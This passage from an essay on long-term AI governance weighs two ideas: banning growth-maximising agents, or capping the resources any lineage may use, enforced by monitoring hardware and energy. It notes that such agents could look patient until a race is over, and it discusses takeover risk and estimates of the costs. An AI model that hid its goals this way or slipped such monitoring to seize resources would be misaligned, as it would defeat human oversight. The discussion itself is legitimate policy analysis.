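The ban would still be intrusive. Somebody would have to inspect new minds before anyone ran them, and a growth-maximising agent can look exactly like a patient one until the race is over. Agents could also want growth to varying degrees, so the inspectors would have to draw a line somewhere and could abuse that power. Carlsmith compares such control to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. If the forbidden minds would have had good lives, preventing them would be a loss in itself.

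A ban would also not stop ordinary value erosion. If Hanson's prediction is right, selection would keep producing new agents that want growth for its own sake.

Limiting what agents do would avoid some of these problems. A cap on the resources any lineage could claim or use would let growth-maximising agents exist without letting them take over. Inspectors could enforce the cap by monitoring hardware and energy use, which is easier than judging motives and harder to turn into persecution.

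How much risk is worth taking to restrain competition depends partly on whether peaceful agents could defend themselves using few resources. One reader who replied to Carlsmith thought it about 80% likely that defenders would have the advantage in space, and estimated that leaving growth-maximising agents alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. On that estimate, even a limit that prevented the entire loss would do more harm than good if it had more than a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny that made the future worthless.
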